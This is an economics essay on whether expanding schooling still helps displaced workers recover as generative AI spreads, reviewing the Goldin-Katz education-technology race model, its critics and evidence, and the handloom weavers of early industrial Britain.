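# Education, displaced workers and generative AI: does more schooling still lead to work that machines cannot do?

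## The argument and its terms

Since the late eighteenth century, machines have repeatedly taken over paid work, and over much of the same period young people have stayed in school longer and longer. A common reading of economic history is that machines took the simpler work, schools prepared people for harder work that machines could not do, and most people eventually became better off, though sometimes only after a long time. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text, code and analysis on request, has put that reading in doubt. It performs tasks that used to require a degree, and it can also do the exercises through which students learn to perform them.

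The argument has four steps. First, a machine takes over tasks that workers used to do. Employers then want more people for work the machine cannot do. Schools and colleges prepare people for that work. Finally, pay and employment recover.

In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, a talk to central bankers at Jackson Hole, the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz (2025) said that electrification and computers had often favoured the better educated. In the slides, Katz describes two shifts in the United States. Factories eroded the skills of artisans but raised demand for "mass expertise", which high school graduates brought to production and clerical jobs. Computers then eroded routine clerical and production skills, and demand moved to "elite expertise", the specialist knowledge and high-stakes decisions for which people go to college. On AI, Katz only asks which expertise it will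 erode, which it will augment, and which new expertise employers will want.

Any link can fail even if the one before it holds. The first textile mills, for instance, took work from skilled artisans and gave much of the remaining work to children, so the first link held but the second did not. Most of the measured evidence on all four links comes from the United States and may not apply to countries that built their schools at a different time or pace.

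### Terms

A *cognitive ceiling* is the most demanding mental work that schooling in a given period prepares an ordinary worker to do. The phrase comes from Aysa Fan's *Can the Recovery Mechanism Survive AI?* (2026), a University of Illinois paper. When few Americans went past eighth grade, the ceiling was perhaps handling a written order and doing some arithmetic. Once most finished high school, it was closer to keeping a firm's accounts.

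*Displacement* is the loss of a job, or of the demand for a skill, because a machine now does the task. Fan retells the case of six hundred New York lamplighters who went on strike in 1907 as electric lights replaced gas. Their trade was gone within twenty years. *Incumbents* are workers already in an occupation when a machine arrives, such as a forty-year-old lamplighter, and *entrants* are younger people who have yet to choose one, such as his daughter at school. *Retraining* means teaching adults who have lost or may lose their work the skills for a different job, for example through a course that prepares a laid-off machinist to work as an electrician.

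*Human capital* is the knowledge and skill a person has gained through schooling, training and practice, such as a nurse's degree and ten years on the ward. Some of it is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people cannot fully put into words, like an experienced nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse. A *routine task*, such as working out a payroll, can be written down as explicit rules and so done by conventional software or machinery. Katz points out that an engineer who programs a task must first spell out its steps, which is why clerical work was so easy to computerize and tacit knowledge kept its value. Machine learning infers the steps from examples, so non-routine tasks are no longer necessarily safe from automation by software.

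Four terms come from the study of wages. *Skill-biased technical change* is new technology that raises the demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones, as when an office buys computers, hires two analysts and lets its filing clerks go. *Relative supply* is the amount of college-educated labour available compared with high-school-educated labour, and *relative demand* is the same ratio for the labour employers want. Suppose a town has 20 college graduates for every 80 high school graduates, but its employers, at current pay, want 30 for every 70. Relative demand then exceeds relative supply, and college graduates' pay will tend to rise. The *college wage premium* is the gap between the average pay of the two groups, usually given as a difference in logarithms, so a premium of 0.5 means that college graduates earn about 65 per cent more.

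How far pay moves depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily employers replace one kind of worker with another when relative pay changes. In *The Race between Education and Technology*, Goldin and Katz (2007) prefer a value of 1.64 for college and high school workers in the United States. At that value, a 10 per cent rise in the relative supply of graduates lowers their relative pay by about 6 per cent if demand is unchanged.

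*AI exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. It is high for translators and low for roofers. Exposure does not measure job losses, because a translator who works twice as fast may find more customers, or the agency may need half as many translators. Some researchers count only the tasks for which people already use AI. Using that measure, Fan found average exposure of 12 to 13 per cent in American occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree, and below 1 per cent in those that require little or no preparation.

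### Three claims that are often run together

The historical pattern contains at least three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. People who cite the pattern tend to treat it as a single fact.

There is little dispute that the next generation in the United States was better educated. Goldin and Katz put high school graduates at 5.4 per cent of the American labour force in 1910. The relative supply of high school graduates grew almost three times as much over the next twenty years as it had over the previous twenty. Between 1960 and 1980, 92 per cent of the growth in the relative supply of American-born college labour came from each birth cohort having more schooling than the one before it, and the rest from the size of the young baby-boom cohorts.

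Figures about cohorts cannot show whether the displaced workers themselves recovered. After a wave of automation, a country's lamplighters could all be poor even if their children all had good jobs. Fan quotes the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who writes that the English workers who lost out in the Industrial Revolution "did not live to see the day of the great enrichment."

It is harder still to show that education *caused* the recovery, because other things changed in the same decades. Unions grew, governments set minimum wages, two world wars raised demand for less skilled labour, and immigration to the United States fell sharply after 1914. Goldin and Katz tested the immigration explanation and found that schooling among the American-born did more than eleven times as much as lower immigration to speed up the growth of educated labour after 1910. They also grant that institutions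 mattered a good deal in the 1940s and the late 1970s.

This is strong evidence, but it concerns the gap in pay between more and less educated workers. That gap can narrow without a single displaced worker finding a new job. It can also narrow in a way that helps displaced workers who never return to school, since every teenager who stays on to graduate means one fewer competitor for unskilled work. The best-supported causal claim is therefore quite different from the popular version, in which the weaver or the clerk goes back to school and becomes an engineer.

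### Frey's two kinds of technology

In his 2019 book *The Technology Trap*, Frey, who works at Oxford, offered a way to tell the harmful episodes from the benign ones. Enabling technologies make people more productive in tasks they already do, or create new tasks. Fan's examples from the book include the telescope and the spreadsheet. Replacing technologies, like the power loom, "render jobs and skills redundant" (quoted in a City Journal review). A replacing technology sets off the first of the four links, and an enabling technology helps to supply the second.

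Frey uses the distinction to divide history into periods. Early factory machinery was of the replacing kind. As a result, Liam Kennedy notes in his review of the book for the LSE Business Review, British output per worker grew by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 while real weekly wages grew by only 12 per cent. Factory electrification in the twentieth century was enabling, and workers bargained over their share of the gains instead of smashing machines as their predecessors had. In Frey's view, computers were again a replacing technology.

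The *City Journal* reviewer thinks Frey's distinction between enabling and replacing technologies fails. If two people each make five widgets a day, and a new tool lets one of them make ten, the tool has enabled one and replaced the other. The assembly line belongs to Frey's enabling era, yet within a year it cut the labour needed to build a Model T from about twelve hours to an hour and a half. Worse, the reviewer says, Frey reasons backwards from wages, classing a technology as replacing if they fell and enabling if they rose.

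The widget example is weaker than it looks because it assumes that customers will only ever buy ten widgets. When cars became cheap, people bought many more of them, and manufacturing took on more operators. But this reply also implies that whether a machine enables or replaces workers depends on how much more people buy when the price falls and on who can do the remaining work, neither of which can be determined from the machine alone. The charge of circularity therefore mostly stands, at least against anyone who hopes to classify a new technology in advance. Frey's terms still work for a particular group of workers at a particular time, since a program that drafts contracts may enable a senior lawyer and replace a junior one.

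### Who relies on the pattern, and who doubts it

Goldin and Katz, the scholars cited most often for the pattern, reach a conditional conclusion that prosperity will be widely shared if workers have flexible skills and schooling expands enough. In their account, education kept ahead of technology from 1915 to 1980 and then fell behind, so for a long stretch the fourth link held poorly for people without degrees. Katz now limits the claim further, and said at Jackson Hole that the framework accounts "for the most part" for American wages up to around 2015. According to the accompanying slides, rising returns to education account for 75 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 per cent of the rise between 2000 and 2023.

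Frey relies on education too, but is less confident about pay. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Frey said a degree is still worth having because it develops abilities in which people keep an advantage over AI, such as creativity and complex social interaction. Frey also expects downward pressure on knowledge workers' wages, because AI that makes their jobs easier will let employers move the work to countries where labour is cheaper.

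Much education policy takes the pattern for granted. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), an expert report from the body that advises the US government on science, credits the expansion of high schools and colleges with helping to spread prosperity during electrification and computerization. Matt Barnum's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs*, a June 2026 column for the American education news site Chalkbeat, traces how this assumption affected classrooms. President Clinton liked to tell audiences that "what you earn depends on what you learn." Kindergartens replaced some play with academic content, states held schools accountable for test scores and graduation rates, and high schools added college preparation courses.

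Fan's *The Recovery Mechanism* (April 2026) is the most direct statement that the pattern may be ending. It challenges an assumption that economists seldom state, that whatever a new technology does to jobs, it leaves education intact as the means by which the next generation adapts. Fan argues that generative AI undermines this assumption because it can do the advanced work that teaching used to shift to and can spare students the effort that learning requires. The essay overstates the historical record. Fan writes that education was the mechanism of adaptation "every single time", but Goldin and Katz offer an explanation of pay gaps in one country that works better for some decades than for others. Fan later allows that education may still offer a way up, and that schools may need to teach capacities they have never had to name, such as judgment under real uncertainty.

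Barnum is more tentative. He writes that new technology led the American economy to require more education for more than a century, and that AI could do the opposite by replacing large numbers of white-collar workers. He cites an experiment in which highly educated people did much better than others on a workplace problem, but the gap shrank substantially when both groups could use AI. He adds that AI might equally supplement office work or create more of it, and concludes that "no one really knows".

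### What would count as a break

A claim that the pattern has broken should be testable. Three observations could show it to be wrong, but each is easy to mistake for something else.

*Falling demand for educated labour.* A shrinking college wage premium does not by itself show that demand has fallen. From 1910 to 1930 the premium for white-collar work in the United States fell by about 1.3 per cent a year, but Goldin and Katz calculate that relative demand for educated workers grew by 2.4 per cent a year. The premium fell because supply grew faster, at 4.5 per cent. Slower growth in demand would not be enough to implicate generative AI either, since Katz finds a slowdown in the 1990s and 2000s, well before the technology arrived. Stronger evidence would be a fall in graduates' relative pay or employment while their relative supply was growing slowly or not at all.

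A long list of difficult tasks that AI can do does not show that there is no harder work left to teach, because the list covers only work that exists today. Most current American work is in job specialties that appeared after 1940, according to the research that Katz cites. The test is therefore who does new work as it appears. If AI does it from the start, and more cheaply, the second link fails. It would be nearly as bad if the only work left were beyond what an ordinary person could learn in a reasonable number of years, because the argument depends on what ordinary workers can learn, not on what the best mathematicians can.

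*Schooling that no longer produces skill.* Economists usually measure the supply of skill by counting years of school or degrees. Fan points out that this worked partly because students could not easily complete a course without doing the thinking. If they now can, the measured supply of skill could keep growing while the real supply shrank, and only tests of what graduates can do unaided would reveal the difference. Employers would presumably notice in time and pay less for degrees. In wage statistics this would look the same as falling demand for educated people, but it would need a different remedy, which is to repair the teaching.

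## How the supply of schooling and the demand for skill set wages

In 1974 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described graduates' pay as the outcome of a race in which technology raises the demand for educated labour and schooling raises the supply. The pay gap between graduates and other workers widens when demand grows faster than supply.

Katz and Kevin Murphy turned the idea into a statistical model in 1992 to explain why the college wage premium in the United States had risen since the late 1960s even though graduates had become far more numerous. They concluded that demand for graduates must have grown faster than their supply. Goldin and Katz took the model back to 1914 in their 2008 book, *The Race between Education and Technology*. In *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (2020), Autor, Goldin and Katz updated it to 2017 and traced pay gaps back to 1825 by comparing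 clerks with production workers. Those gaps widened through the nineteenth century, when few people could go to high school, and narrowed after 1914 as high schools spread. The college premium fell until 1950, recovered, fell again in the 1970s, and rose above its 1914 level after 1980.

### The wage equation

The model treats the whole economy as one producer that uses two kinds of labour. College labour, C, consists of college graduates plus half of the people who started college and did not finish. High school labour, H, is everyone else. Output Q depends on both:

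Q = [α(aC)^ρ + (1 − α)(bH)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a and b measure how productive each group is, and α is the share of work activities that falls to college labour. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one group can replace the other. The model assumes that σ lies between zero and infinity. If it were zero, employers would need the two groups in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. If it were infinite, a graduate could always replace a set number of high school workers, and relative pay would not depend on relative numbers at all.

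It also assumes that pay equals marginal product. An employer in a competitive market keeps hiring graduates until the last one adds only as much to output as that person costs, and does the same with high school workers. Relative pay then equals the ratio of the two marginal products, which are the derivatives of Q with respect to C and H:

college wage / high school wage = [α/(1 − α)] × (a/b)^ρ × (C/H)^(ρ − 1)

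Since ρ − 1 equals −1/σ, taking logarithms gives the wage equation:

ln(college wage / high school wage) = [D − ln(C/H)] / σ

The left side is the college wage premium and C/H is relative supply. Relative demand, D, combines the technology terms: D = σ ln[α/(1 − α)] + (σ − 1) ln(a/b). Technology can raise the demand for graduates by shifting activities to them, which raises α, or by making them more productive relative to other workers, which raises a/b. Higher relative productivity raises demand only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, a tool that doubled every analyst's output would make employers want relatively fewer analysts. American estimates of σ mostly lie between 1 and 2.5, so economists count both changes as skill-biased technical change.

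### The numbers from 1939 to 2017

To estimate σ, Autor and colleagues assumed that demand followed a smooth trend, with some allowance for wage-setting in the 1940s. They could then use periods when supply grew unusually fast or slowly to measure how strongly pay responds, and they estimated σ at 1.62. Rearranging the wage equation then gives the growth of demand as the growth of relative supply plus σ times the growth of the premium.

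| Change per decade, in logarithms | 1939–79 | 1979–2017 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| College wage premium | −0.022 | +0.072 | +0.094 |
| Relative supply | +0.310 | +0.213 | −0.097 |
| Relative demand (calculated) | +0.27 | +0.33 | +0.06 |

Growth in demand was 0.310 − 1.62 × 0.022 = 0.274 for 1939–79 and 0.213 + 1.62 × 0.072 = 0.330 for 1979–2017. It rose a little between the two periods, while growth in supply fell a good deal, by 0.097. Dividing that fall by 1.62 gives 0.060, or 64 per cent of the 0.094 increase in the wage premium's growth. Autor and colleagues, using unrounded inputs, attribute 62 per cent to slower growth in supply and 38 per cent to faster growth in demand. With data to 2023, Katz attributes three-quarters to supply and one-quarter to demand.

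The relative supply of college graduates grew more slowly because schooling almost stopped rising. For 75 years each generation of Americans had spent about two years longer in school than its parents, but people born in 1966 had barely more schooling than people born in 1951. If relative supply had kept growing by 0.31 a decade after 1979, and demand had changed as it actually did, the college wage premium would have risen by only about 0.012 a decade. College graduates in 2017 would then have earned about 56 per cent more than high school graduates, instead of 96 per cent more.

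These results depend heavily on σ, because the contribution of supply is 0.097/σ. The slowdown in schooling would explain the whole change in the premium's growth if σ were 1, but about 41 per cent of it if σ were 2.5, which is still within the usual range of estimates.

### How much of inequality comes from schooling

The college premium is only one part of wage inequality. Autor and colleagues found that changes in the returns to schooling accounted for 57 per cent of the rise in the variance of log hourly wages between 1980 and 2017. They calculated how much the variance would change if the workers of 1980 had earned the 2017 returns and if the workers of 2017 had earned the 1980 returns, then averaged the two results. The return to a year of college, measured in log wages, rose from 0.076 to 0.141, and the return to a year of graduate school rose from 0.067 to 0.176. The return to a year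 of school before college stayed about the same.

The share explained drops from 75 per cent in 1980–2000 to 38 per cent in 2000–2017, and Katz's figure, which runs to 2023, is lower still at 33 per cent. Inequality grew at about the same rate in both periods, but after 2000 it grew mostly among college graduates, while the spread of wages among people without degrees hardly changed. A model that treats all graduates as alike cannot explain this pattern, which suggests that more degrees would do less to narrow pay differences now than in the 1980s.

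### Demand that nobody observes

Economists infer D from wages and supply, so it also includes the effect of anything else that changes relative pay. If a union contract raises the pay of high school workers by 5 per cent, the premium falls by about 0.05 and the calculated demand for graduates falls by 0.08, even though no employer wants fewer of them.

Autor and colleagues accept much of this. They attribute the premium's steep fall in the 1940s to strong unions, tight labour markets and government pressure on wages, and its fall in the late 1970s to union gains and higher minimum wages. They also allow that some of what they measure as faster growth in demand after 1979 may be the effect of those institutions' decline. Their estimate of supply's share may be too high as well, because unions and the minimum wage weakened in the same years in which schooling stalled, and leaving them out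 of the regression may make the effect of schooling look larger than it was. In that case σ is higher than 1.62 and supply matters less.

The reply is that demand did shift, because the share of educated workers rose within industries, and within single firms, even as those workers became more expensive. Falling unionization among the less educated would not produce that pattern, since it makes them cheaper to hire. Katz adds more direct evidence, including studies of the arrival of broadband in Norway and of American regions with more or fewer industrial robots. Together this makes a good case that technology raised the demand for skill, but it does not show how much of D is due to technology.

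In *Labor Day 2025* (2025), an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, James K. Galbraith rejects the framework altogether. He argues that macroeconomic and political events set the structure of pay, and that employers in financial difficulty cut hiring and leave salaries unchanged. His example is Katz's own profession, where only three of Katz's seven new PhDs found tenure-track posts in 2025, yet economics departments did not offer the others the same jobs for less money. One bad hiring season is weak evidence against a model of pay over decades, but it is a reason for caution over shorter periods. The premium compares only people who have jobs, and a fall in demand may reduce hiring before it reduces pay.

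### Does the model predict?

The economic historian Joseph Francis makes the most detailed case against the model in *Specification Searching in the Race between Education and Technology* (2026). He re-estimated its successive versions using Autor and colleagues' data, extended to 2023, and tested each on years it had not been fitted to.

The 1992 version, fitted to 1963–87, predicts a much higher premium by 2005 than the United States had. Autor, Katz and Melissa Kearney had already noticed this in 2008, and they improved the fit by allowing demand growth to slow from 1992. Their version fits badly when extended back to 1914. Goldin and Katz's book then added another change in demand growth in 1959 and a one-off adjustment for 1949. Francis extended that version forward from 2005 and found that it predicts a surge in the premium, which barely moved.

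Francis complains that economists made each repair after a failure and had no theory for most of the dates. In the book's preferred version, relative demand grows by 1.5 per cent a year until 1959, by 4.4 per cent until 1992 and by 3.0 per cent afterwards. Yet in the book's narrative, demand grows at a similar rate throughout the century, and supply accounts for the changes in relative wages. The criticism also applies to the worked example above, where demand looks fairly steady across 1939–79 and 1979–2017 partly because each period averages a stretch of fast growth with a slower one.

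Francis also finds that relative supply accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in the premium, while time trends and breaks account for about 80 per cent. Supply can still be important, because when two strong forces push in opposite directions for decades, neither need explain much of the remaining movement.

Another criticism is that the relationship may be spurious, because two series that both drift upwards for decades tend to correlate even if they are unrelated. In tests on 61 years of data, Francis mostly did not find the stable long-run link that a real relationship should produce, but grants that such tests often miss a link in so short a series. Comparing year-to-year changes avoids the problem of drift. In that comparison, a 10 per cent rise in relative supply went with a fall of about 0.5 per cent in graduates' relative pay, whereas the model implies a fall of 6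 per cent. The margin of error on the estimate runs from a fall of 2 per cent to a rise of 1 per cent.

So the full effect does not appear within a year. It could build up slowly, since employers take time to reorganize work around a better-educated labour force. Survey errors in the yearly supply figures would also make the estimate too small. But the close fit that persuaded many readers of the 2008 book is much weaker evidence than it looks. It remains plausible that having more graduates holds down graduate pay, but there are grounds for only little confidence in a precise figure such as 62 per cent.

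Econ Journal Watch (2026), which published the critique, invited the economists concerned to reply in a future issue. Katz had already given a partial answer in 2025, when he said the framework needed "tweaks" for this century and pointed to research that adds the minimum wage to the model. A rising minimum wage lifts pay at the bottom, so a smaller slowdown in the demand for graduates can explain why the premium levelled off. Adding the minimum wage is a better repair than adding a break at a convenient date, because anyone can look up its level, but it means giving up the claim that schooling and technology alone explain the premium.

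### Why the premium stopped rising

American college graduates earned about 39 per cent more than high school graduates in 1980 and about 79 per cent more in 2000, according to McKay's *What happened to the college wage premium?* (2025), an article for the Minneapolis Fed. (Autor and colleagues measure this premium differently and get higher figures.) In 2023 the premium was slightly below its 2000 level. It fell after 2022, according to Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), but it had stopped rising two decades earlier.

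Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025) conclude in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* that slower growth in demand for graduates was the main cause of the stagnation. Supply also grew, with graduates' share of the labour force aged 25 and over rising from 31 per cent in 2000 to 45 per cent in early 2025, but it had been growing in the 1980s too, when the premium soared. They split American workers into sixteen groups by age and sex, because women had become about half of the college-educated workforce, and fitted the traditional model to data for 1961–96. When projected forward, the model overstates the 2023 premium by about 25 log points. Letting both the growth of demand and the elasticity of substitution change over time removed most of this error. In their estimates, demand for graduates grew ever more slowly after the mid-1980s and began to lower the premium around 2010.

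The elasticity of substitution between college and high school graduates rose from about 2.5 in the earlier period to about 6 in the later one, so employers had become more willing to hire high school graduates when college graduates grew more expensive. If that is right, it weakens the case for expanding colleges to narrow pay gaps, because at an elasticity of 6, a 10 per cent rise in the relative supply of college graduates lowers their relative pay by only 1.6 per cent.

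However, the figure of 6 is very uncertain, because the standard error that Bengali and colleagues report is compatible with values from about 3 to more than 30. Their preferred model is also open to Francis's objection, since its good fit comes from extra terms that let demand and substitution follow curved trends over time. By the end of the period, the model implies that a growing supply of graduates *raises* their relative pay, though Bengali and colleagues put little weight on this result.

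Job adverts provide some separate evidence of the slowdown. In 2010 American employers posted 1.2 online adverts that required a degree for every one that did not, and by 2020 they posted only 0.6. Part of that fall may have occurred because more employers of less educated workers started advertising online. Bengali told McKay that the slowdown began too early to be "attributable specifically to AI". McKay suggests it happened because computers, once used mostly by graduates, had become familiar to nearly everyone.

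### A premium for learning new technology

Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) build a theory around that kind of familiarity in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*. In their theory, graduates have an advantage because they learn new technologies sooner, and it fades as each technology becomes standardized and other workers learn it too. In the traditional model, by contrast, technology makes graduates permanently more useful.

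Graduates' pay premium then depends on the age of the technologies in use. If inventions arrive at a steady rate, even a very high one, the mix of old and new technologies stays the same and so does the premium. If the rate speeds up, new technologies make up more of the mix and the premium rises, then falls back as those technologies age. This can happen even if the new inventions favour graduates no more than earlier ones did.

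To measure this, the economists looked for two-word technical terms that appear in many American patents but not in English texts from before 1930, matched them to Wikipedia entries on technologies, and searched for them in 300 million job adverts. *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2026) summarizes the results, which cover 6,259 technologies. The share of jobs involving a technology that require a degree falls from 57 per cent when the technology is new to 34 per cent eighty years later. About 25 to 30 new technologies a year appeared before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s, and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. Given those numbers, the model produces a 32 per cent rise in the college premium between 1980 and 2010 and then a levelling off, without the economists having to add a break at a chosen date.

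The theory also fits facts that the two-group model leaves out. The technology most common in job adverts is 34 years old in the densest 1 per cent of American areas and 48 years old in the less dense half, and the premium rose most in the dense areas. In research covered by the same NBER summary, Autor and three co-authors find that the pay advantage of new job titles fades in a similar way. Titles that entered the census list between 2000 and 2018 pay 4.7 log points more than comparable older work, while titles from the 1970s pay slightly less.

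The evidence that technologies need fewer graduates as they age is somewhat indirect. The adverts date from 2010 to 2023, so they don't show how many graduates the technologies of the 1940s needed when they were new, and those technologies may always have needed fewer. An earlier draft, *New Technologies and the College Premium* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2025), partly answers this by following individual technologies through the years of the adverts, when the demand for graduates also declines. Another problem is that the draft measures education by the share of graduates in each occupation in 2010, rather than from the adverts themselves, so every advert for a paralegal counts as 45 per cent college work.

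The theory also does not replace skill-biased technical change. The model reproduces the rise in the premium when the supply of graduates stays fixed, but that supply grew so much that this alone would have lowered the premium by about 80 log points. Once Hassan and colleagues allow for this, the faster arrival of technologies explains only about a quarter of the growth in demand since 1980. The rest is unexplained, much like D in the older model.

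If graduates earn more because they learn unfamiliar tools quickly, their premium lasts only as long as unfamiliar tools keep arriving and still take some learning. The theory also implies that workers without degrees can gain without more schooling, because the tools eventually become simple enough for them to use. In the 2025 draft, a surge of new technologies does little for anyone's wages in the first ten years, raises graduates' pay over the next ten, and benefits other workers only after that. A worker without a degree who lost a job at forty when the surge began would therefore be at least sixty before benefiting.

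## The first factories in Britain: displacement long before mass schooling

Britain is the earliest large test of the pattern because it mechanized cotton spinning from the 1770s and cotton weaving from the 1810s. This was long before mass schooling. In England and Wales, Parliament committed to putting an elementary school within reach of every child only in 1870. It made attendance compulsory in 1880, and most schools charged fees until 1891.

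### How the factory divided the work

Before the factories, families wove cloth at home. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, draw on the historian E. P. Thompson's account of such a household. Young children wound thread onto bobbins, older ones checked the cloth for faults, and the adults wove, choosing when to start and stop. A power loom threw the shuttle automatically, so factory workers mainly watched the machine, mended broken threads and replaced empty bobbins. Employers gave these simpler tasks to women and children, whom they paid less than men. By the mid-1820s, one boy with two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home. Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, notes that the first power-loom weavers were nearly all women, and that in 1824 the only men in the weaving sheds were usually the dressers,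 who prepared the threads for the loom.

Spinning had gone through a similar change earlier, with a better result for workers. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795 it took 300. Many people who had spun at home lost that work, but cheap yarn greatly increased demand for weavers, and weaving was easy to learn, so thousands of former spinners took it up. The economist David Ricardo may have had this case in mind in 1819, when he told Parliament that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. Two years later he changed his position in a new chapter of his main book. Acemoglu and Johnson think the plight of the weavers probably persuaded him.

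### The handloom weavers

Handloom weaving had its best years between about 1780 and 1800. According to Chapman, weavers of fine muslin wore top boots and ruffled shirts to deliver their cloth, and objected to other craftsmen using their rooms in the public houses. Figures collected by Acemoglu and Johnson show that weavers' pay then collapsed while their number kept growing.

| Year | Handloom weavers in cotton | Average weekly pay | Power looms in Britain |
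|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20s 0d | hardly any |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8s 3d | 14,150 |
| 1830 | 240,000 | 6s 3d | about 100,000 by 1833 |

Workers in cotton factories earned about 10 shillings a week in both 1806 and 1820, while handloom weavers went from earning twice as much as that to a fifth less. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly pay bought 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat around 1800, but only 83 pounds by the early 1830s. Those figures are for the badly paid end of the trade, but Chapman thought they held roughly for a large part of it.

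Most of these people still had work, and some worked sixteen hours a day, but demand for their skill declined over decades. The number of handloom weavers began to fall only after the early 1830s, and the trade eventually disappeared.

The power loom explains only part of the collapse in handloom weavers' pay. In 1813 Britain had only 2,400 power looms and more than 200,000 handloom weavers, yet Chapman estimates that the weavers' pay fell by 30 to 50 per cent in the fifteen years before 1815. Handloom weaving was easy to learn and had drawn in too many people, and war and bad harvests made things worse. After 1815 pay fell by another half to two-thirds. Machines are a much better explanation for this later fall, since other workers were by then suffering less.

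Some historians stress pride as a reason the weavers stayed in their trade, since going into a mill meant giving up control of their own day. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this as part of the explanation but put more weight on the lack of alternatives. No other industry in Lancashire was booming, spinning was already mechanized, and until the 1820s the cotton factories did not grow fast enough to employ many weavers. When the weaving sheds did expand, their owners mostly hired women and children.

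Poverty also kept some weavers from switching to work that needed very little training. Chapman mentions weavers who could not spare the few days it took to learn another kind of work, or the 20 shillings it cost to refit a loom. For the worst-paid weavers, who earned 5 or 6 shillings a week, that was nearly a month's pay. Whole villages did manage to switch to linen, however.

Skill still protected some weavers. Government commissioners who investigated the trade from 1839 found that weavers on the most demanding cloth earned between 20 and 28 shillings a week. They had learned this skill at the loom rather than at school. Among poor weavers, displacement reduced the next generation's schooling. Parents who could not clothe their children stopped sending them even to Sunday school, and many children received no teaching at all.

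### Wages that lagged behind output

The weavers were an extreme case. The average British worker did better, but historians disagree about how much. Frey's figures for 1780 to 1840, a 46 per cent rise in output per worker and a 12 per cent rise in real wages, come from *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). The economic historian Robert Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, as the period was ending. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

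| Growth per year, per cent | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Allen explains both the pause and its end by the supply of capital. The new inventions made machines and factories more valuable, so profits rose at the expense of wages. Owners reinvested much of their profit, and by the middle of the century they had built up enough capital to match the new technology. From then on, wages grew with output. In Allen's model, output depends on land, capital and the number of workers, with an index of technology that makes each worker more productive. The model has no separate term for schooling, so the index would include any contribution from better-educated workers. The model can reproduce the recovery of wages without such a contribution, but it does not rule it out.

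Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes several parts of this. He puts the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 at 39 per cent, and points out that Allen's own cost-of-living index gives a rise in real wages of 18 per cent. That leaves a much smaller gap between output and wages than the one Frey made famous. Other historians estimate larger wage gains over the same period, with Gregory Clark finding 46.5 per cent and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf 35 per cent. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their wage data, and Allen had already rejected Clark's earlier series as unconvincing.

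The deeper disagreement is about who received the gains. Labour's share of national income is

labour's share = (w/p) / (Y/L)

where w is the money wage, Y is real output, L is the number of workers and p is the price of what the country produces. Allen used the price of what workers *bought*. The two prices moved apart, because Britain produced and exported cotton goods that were rapidly getting cheaper while its workers spent most of their money on food and other necessities. With the price of output in the formula, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, where Allen's estimates fall to 44 per cent. Profits did take a growing share, but in Crafts's figures it came mostly from landowners. Allen had also checked the shares in current prices, and found a milder fall in labour's share, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841.

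The choice between the competing series does not affect the account of what happened to the weavers, but Crafts has the better data on output, since annual estimates became available only after Allen wrote. Even so, Crafts finds that living standards rose little. In the fifty years to 1820, output per worker grew by 16 per cent and the average worker's purchasing power by 12 per cent. He considers even this a good result, because in earlier times such rapid population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

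### Did the new industries need less skill?

De Pleijt and Weisdorf (2015), in *Human Capital Formation from Occupations*, used the occupations of more than 30,000 men in the registers of 26 English parishes between 1550 and 1850 to estimate skill levels, grading each job by the education and training it required. The share of men in unskilled work rose from 20 per cent in the late sixteenth century to 39 per cent in the early nineteenth. Most of the rise came after 1700, and nearly all of it was among manual workers. Men who built and ran machines became slightly more common, but not enough to make up for the shrinking share of weavers, tanners and smiths.

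The early registers are a weak point because they give an occupation for only 13 per cent of men before 1600, compared with 69 per cent after 1800. If clergymen at first wrote down only the more respectable trades, the workforce would seem to lose skill even if nothing had changed. De Pleijt and Weisdorf therefore repeated the analysis using only years in which at least 95 per cent of the men had a recorded occupation, and the result held. It also agrees with scattered national estimates going back to 1688.

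But factories cannot have caused all of the decline in skill. It started well before them and was just as visible in farming, where large estates replaced smallholders with hired labourers. The study also leaves out women, who did much of the simplest factory work.

A later study, *Human Capital Formation during the First Industrial Revolution* (De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf, 2019), seems at first to contradict it. The study compared English counties by the number of steam engines installed by 1800, and graded the jobs of 2.6 million men recorded as fathers in baptism registers from 1813 to 1820. Counties with more engines had fewer unskilled men and more engineers, millwrights and machine makers. To check that the engines were the cause, the study also compared counties with more or less coal-bearing rock, because the engines burned coal. By this method, going from no engines to the number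 in the West Riding of Yorkshire lowered the unskilled share by 13 percentage points, from an average of 42 per cent.

The same increase in engines cut the number of primary schools per person by 64 per cent relative to the average, and lowered women's literacy. It had no significant effect on men's literacy or on the share of children enrolled in school. Rural Westmorland had no steam engines and five times as many schools per person as neighbouring Lancashire, which had 265 engines.

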